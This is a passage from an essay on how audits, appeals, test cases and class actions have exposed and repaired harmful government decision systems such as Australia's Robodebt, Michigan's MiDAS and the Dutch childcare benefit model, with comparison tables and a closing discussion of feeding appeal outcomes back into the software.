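| Audit | What the auditors could see | Publicity | Who could compel a change | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | Inputs, scores and patients' health | High | State regulators, perhaps | Bias down 84% in a test |
| Tax audit selection | Full tax records, with help from inside | High | The IRS's own leaders | EITC audits down 53%, no result on race |
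| Dutch student grants | Agency records and national statistics | High | The minister | Profile dropped, repayments ordered |
| Face analysis | Only the product's answers | High, with companies named | Nobody | Errors down 18 to 30 points |
| New York hiring tools | Data from employers or vendors, often incomplete | Low, with audits scattered over many websites | The city, but only to require an audit | None that shows a change in hiring |
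| Veterans' appeals | Complete files | Low, with memos sent to the judge | The judge | No appreciable effect |

Auditors did not need inside access to change a system, and having it did not guarantee change. The face-analysis researchers never saw the companies' code, while the Board's lawyers had full access. Access mattered more for finding the cause of a problem. In the health and tax studies, the researchers had outcomes as well as scores, so they could trace the bias to what the program was built to find, which showed the operator what to change. An impact ratio of 0.7 in a New York audit indicates a possible problem but not how to fix it.

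All four audits that led to some change received publicity, and in each one outsiders published a simple, damaging comparison about a named agency or product. New York's audits are also public, but they are spread across company websites and few people have a reason to read them. A single city page listing every employer's ratios, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would cost little and might create much more pressure to change the worst tools.

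Formal power is probably more important than it looks in this table. The face-analysis companies made changes although nobody could force them to, but their customers could go elsewhere, unlike benefit claimants. At public agencies, the change came from someone with authority over the program, such as the Dutch minister. The Gujarat pollution trial also suggests that formal power matters, since emissions fell most at the plants that faced the harshest penalties.

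Repeat testing may itself encourage repairs, because a company that expects a second test has more to lose by doing nothing. It also keeps organizations from getting credit for changes they haven't made. TIGTA's counts confirmed that the IRS reduced EITC audits as promised, but without a count by race, nobody can confirm that it also narrowed the racial gap.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, and the four with some change are not a fair sample of audits. Researchers, journalists and companies all have reasons to publicise an audit that worked. Suppose 20 of every 100 audits lead to a repair, and people publish 15 of those 20 but only 20 of the 80 that changed nothing. A reader would find 35 published audits, 15 of them successful, and conclude that audits work 43 per cent of the time, more than twice the true rate. Audits that companies commission and keep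 private would not appear in the count.

Public watchdogs such as TIGTA and the Comptroller are less prone to this distortion because they routinely publish their reports whether the findings are good or bad. TIGTA found a large change in the number of audits but no measure of fairness, and the Comptroller found that the city hardly enforced the law. Their results are probably closer to what an ordinary audit achieves than the 84 per cent from the Impact Pro test.

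## When one challenge repairs the whole system

Irene's win at the tribunal got her paid but left the duplicate payroll entries in other people's records. Some challenges have stopped or repaired a system for everyone, but they usually took several years and required more than an ordinary appeal.

### Why a lost appeal can leave the rule in place

A tribunal's ruling on one benefit claim usually isn't binding in the next, so an agency can lose an appeal and keep applying the same rule to other claims. Court rulings carry more weight, but American agencies sometimes decline to follow them in other people's cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Nonacquiescence* explains that this practice has drawn the most criticism when an agency rejects the case law of the court that will review its decision.

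Benefit hearings are often private, and if the tribunal doesn't publish its reasons, the next claimant's adviser can't cite them. An agency can also avoid a ruling by giving in. If it paid Irene a week before her hearing, it would cost the agency a few months of housing benefit, and the tribunal wouldn't examine its method.

Even a published ruling may not reach anyone who can change the software. The agency's lawyers read it, but a contractor maintains the program. A finding that one claimant earned £620 in March doesn't look like a report of a software fault.

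### Robodebt and the 431 decisions

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering supposed social security overpayments, had all of these obstacles. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and mostly used automated decisions rather than a decision aid. The software took a person's income for a whole period from tax records, divided it evenly between the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

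Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Unless she can disprove this, which often requires payslips from years earlier, she owes a debt.

The government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 people.

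People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did were right. Kyrou (2024) summarised the Royal Commission's findings on those appeals in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The Royal Commission was a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. It found that between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The 431 decisions amount to about one for every thousand of the 433,000 people.

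In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, asked the department to address the legal questions. The department sent written submissions that did not cover whether averaging was lawful, and nobody from the department came to the hearing. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for an appeal, but the department kept its method and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, on the grounds that not every member had rejected averaging.

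The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. It usually published second-tier decisions, but a case reached that tier only if a party unhappy with the first result appealed. Claimants who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The head of the department had a legal duty to consider relevant tribunal decisions but never learned of the adverse ones.

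Internal review offered even less. *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) reports that only 1.1 per cent of debts received a formal internal review, and that many reviewers averaged the income again.

### The test case and the two settlements

A test case is one person's lawsuit that lawyers choose because a ruling would settle the question for many others. Victoria Legal Aid, where Browne and Brumby-Rendell worked, brought its first test case for Madeleine Masterton in February 2019. The government had said she owed A$3,725.04. It cut the debt to A$602.87 within a week of the filing, then recalculated again and reduced it to zero. The government argued that without a debt, the court had nothing left to decide.

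The lawyers filed a second case in June without waiting for a ruling on that argument. Deanna Amato had learned of her A$3,215.38 debt when the government took her tax refund. Once she sued, officials obtained her payslips and found that they had overpaid her by A$1.48. Later calculations showed that they had underpaid her by just over A$480.

This time the lawyers got their ruling. On 27 November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's decision, the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that the government's demand for payment from Amato was invalid. Two weeks before the hearing, the government had told staff to stop raising debts from averaging alone. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government confirmed that it made this change after receiving advice about the legal challenges under way.

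Amato's case established that the method was unlawful, but no one else received money from it. The government later promised to cancel the debts and refund the A$751 million. A class action made those promises legally binding. It also won A$112 million, including legal costs, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). After assessed legal costs of A$8.4 million, that left at most about A$260 each for some 394,000 people.

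The judge thought A$112 million was a very favourable result, partly because he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the class used these documents to seek permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. The government agreed to pay up to another A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

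The New Daily (2026) puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts add up to almost exactly that amount, so most of the figure is probably money the government was never owed.

The government searched its own records for people to refund, and had returned A$707.9 million by the time of the first settlement. People had to register to share in the new compensation from the second settlement. About 125,000 did, according to The New Daily, or fewer than three in ten of the people with an unlawful debt. One objector told the court that many group members were vulnerable and might not realise they had to register, since they had not needed to the first time. Beach approved the scheme anyway, and any compensation left over goes back to the government. A class action can therefore have the same weakness as an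 appeal, because it helps only those who come forward.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud in benefit claims. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later re-examined some of these cases and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings in them were wrong.

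A February 2016 review by the state auditor had already found that only 8 per cent of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Open Minds calls this a 92 per cent error rate, but that figure covers only people who appealed. A second review that April found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they could not appeal in time.

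The 93 per cent probably doesn't apply to every flagged case either. The University of Michigan (2024) estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. If each person had one case, about 75 per cent of the 53,633 findings were wrong, and the cases the state re-examined were wrong more often than the rest. Even at 75 per cent, the failure was extraordinary, and the appeals were a good warning of it.

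Three claimants filed a class action in 2015, and the automated accusations stopped that year. Compensation took much longer, as the state fought the case until the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) allowed the claimants to seek money for the violation of their due-process rights. The state settled for US$20 million three months later. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement excluded some of the wrongly accused because it covered only people from whom the agency had first taken money after a certain date.

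### When the highest court took the agency's side

Australian claimants suffered because tribunal rulings did not bind the department, whereas Dutch parents suffered because the rulings that bound everyone were wrong. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit and used a risk model to help choose whom to check. If a family could not prove that it had paid its full share of the costs, the authority often demanded back the entire year's benefit, so a parent who had fallen a few hundred euros short could owe more than ten thousand.

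Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, held that the law left the authority no choice. Each defeat made the next appeal look less worthwhile and gave officials reason to think they were acting correctly. In October 2019 the Council reversed itself and held that the authority could consider proportionality. By then the authority had been pursuing one group of several hundred families for about five years, despite a critical report from the national ombudsman in 2017.

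Press reports and persistent members of parliament did more than the courts to force a general remedy. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, legislators and judges had all failed the parents. The government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent and resigned in January 2021. The Council of State acknowledged in its own review later that year that it had taken a strict approach for too long.

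The risk model mattered because it helped decide which families the authority checked, but repairing it would not have helped a family that had already lost its benefit under the all-or-nothing rule. An appeal system that fed its results back into the software would have recorded the decisions as correct year after year.

### Lawsuits that stopped a system

Disabled people in the United States have used court injunctions to stop two home-care formulas. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas judged how many hours of help each person needed. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups with fixed hours, and many lost hours although their health had not improved. Legal aid lawyers sued for a few of them, and it emerged during the case that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had affected hundreds of people.

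The claimants won on a different point. The state had not properly told the public that it was replacing the nurses' judgement with an algorithm, so people could not comment. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the method in 2017, and a trial judge struck down the method in May 2018. This protected thousands of people, including those who had never appealed. But a ruling about procedure doesn't prevent a state from adopting another harsh formula after proper notice, and Arkansas introduced a new assessment in 2019.

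Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. After many budgets fell in 2011, claimants filed a suit that became a class action. A federal judge extended protection against the cuts to the whole class while the case continued. In 2016 the judge held that the formula violated due process, partly because the state had built it on unreliable data. The settlement that followed required the state to develop a replacement. Of all these cases, Idaho's shows most clearly why an early injunction matters, because a later ruling can't give a family back the months it spent without a carer.

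Civil society groups sued in 2018 over the Dutch law that authorised SyRI, a welfare-fraud system, without relying on an individual refusal. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal. The ruling ended SyRI about two years after the suit began and protected residents who might never have known that the system had flagged them. This kind of challenge requires a court that will hear organisations without an injured claimant, and many won't.

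### Re-checking past cases in Telangana

Stopping a system protects future claimants, but people it has already harmed need their cases reviewed. The Indian state of Telangana used software that combined government databases to judge whether households still qualified for subsidised food. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the state had cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. In one case, the system apparently confused a poor woman's husband with a car owner who had a similar name.

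An activist brought a case to India's Supreme Court, which in April 2022 ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. Officials received 491,899 requests for re-checking. By July they had processed 205,734 and found 15,471 of those households (7.5 per cent) eligible.

The 7.5 per cent is the share of processed requests, not of all cancelled cards. It excludes families who had died out, moved away or never heard about the re-check, and more than half of the requests had not yet been processed. Even so, the re-check identified 15,471 households that should have been getting food.

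| System | People affected | Time to change | What brought it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 433,000 | About 3 years from the first tribunal rejections to the end of averaging | Test case, then class action and public inquiry |
| MiDAS | About 40,000 | 7 years from lawsuit to settlement | State audit and review, class action |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Tens of thousands of parents | About 5 years for an early group of families | Press, court reversal, parliamentary inquiry |
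| Arkansas home care | Thousands | About 2 years | Injunction |
| Idaho care budgets | About 4,000 | 4 years from lawsuit to ruling | Class action with an early injunction |
| SyRI | Residents of the areas searched | About 2 years | Challenge to the law itself |
| Telangana ration cards | More than 1.8 million households | Up to 8 years from cancellation to the court's order | Court-ordered re-checking |

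Like the well-known audits, these are famous cases, so they are a poor guide to how often a lawsuit changes a system.

### Whether the individual appeals mattered

Supporters of individual rights can reply that these wider actions relied on individual challenges. A court could rule on Robodebt only because Amato had a debt of her own to dispute. Michigan's auditor used the results of appeals to show that something was badly wrong. Australian lawyers later argued that officials had known about the problem, and the tribunal's rejections helped to show that those officials had been told.

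The reply is right about Michigan, where someone outside the agency counted the results, but it is much weaker for Robodebt while the scheme was running. Browne and Brumby-Rendell say their concern about averaging came from what clients told them, after calls for help with these debts had risen by 300 per cent. The tribunal had produced strong evidence by then, but outsiders couldn't see how much there was. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the decision not to appeal had "shielded" the government from adverse publicity.

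In the Netherlands, individual appeals probably did some harm, because the parents' defeats strengthened the rule they were fighting. SyRI's opponents did not use individual appeals. So appeals can supply the evidence for a wider action, but only if claimants have a fair chance of winning and someone with a reason to act can see the pattern. The people who supply that evidence bear the burden of a long dispute, as Masterton and Amato did.

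The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish important first-tier decisions, that departments bring them to the attention of their most senior officials, and that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions. It also asked the government to take account of legal aid's public-interest work when setting its funding. The funding recommendation may matter as much as the others, because legal aid lawyers obtained the ruling.

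### Feeding appeals back into the tool

Australia has since replaced the tribunal and given the new one several ways to act on problems that recur across cases. It must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications, and can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can give rulings that most other members must take into account. The president must also tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems, who then have three months to report on their response.

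Kyrou, who heads the tribunal, is confident that these powers together would have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, but concedes that an agency could still avoid a ruling from the senior panel by settling. In a July conference paper, Kyrou (2026) reports issuing only two notices of systemic problems so far, although the tribunal finishes more than 65,000 cases a year. A member of the registry staff spotted the problem behind one of them, the automatic seizure of tax refunds from people with family benefit debts. An inquiry into it began in November 2025 and was still running when Kyrou wrote the paper.

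The other notice shows why an agency shouldn't rewrite its software after every defeat. The social services department had lost a case about how to spread income over time, and kept using its own interpretation while it appealed. Australia's High Court eventually agreed with the department. If the department had changed its program after the first ruling, it would have had to change it back, and might have made wrong decisions in between.

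The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) sets out sensible options for an agency that disagrees with a ruling on the law. The agency can appeal, ask for the ruling to be suspended, or pause similar cases until the appeal ends. Otherwise it has to apply the ruling to everyone. Pausing cases may leave people waiting months for money, but under this approach Robodebt's managers would at least have had to choose one of these options in public.

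Irene's agency could do much of this without a new law. Suppose 24 claimants win appeals in a year, and 12 tribunal members hear two of these cases each. If 18 of the 24 won because of a corrected payroll entry, no member would see more than two examples. A clerk who recorded the cause of each reversal would notice the pattern within a few months. The clerk should also record the cases the agency conceded before a hearing, because otherwise the agency could keep the count low by settling.

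The agency should then search its database for every refusal in which the payroll record contains a correction, whether or not the person appealed. It can recalculate the earnings, pay those who qualify, and have the contractor fix the payroll data import.

Retraining the model on appeal results is a worse idea. In the earlier example, the agency wrongly refused 200 people and reversed 24 of the refusals. If the contractor labels those 24 as honest and treats every refusal that stands as a case of undeclared income, the other 176 people will be mislabeled. The new model would learn to flag people like those who don't appeal. To retrain it safely, the contractor would need a random sample of claims that someone had decided again with full evidence.
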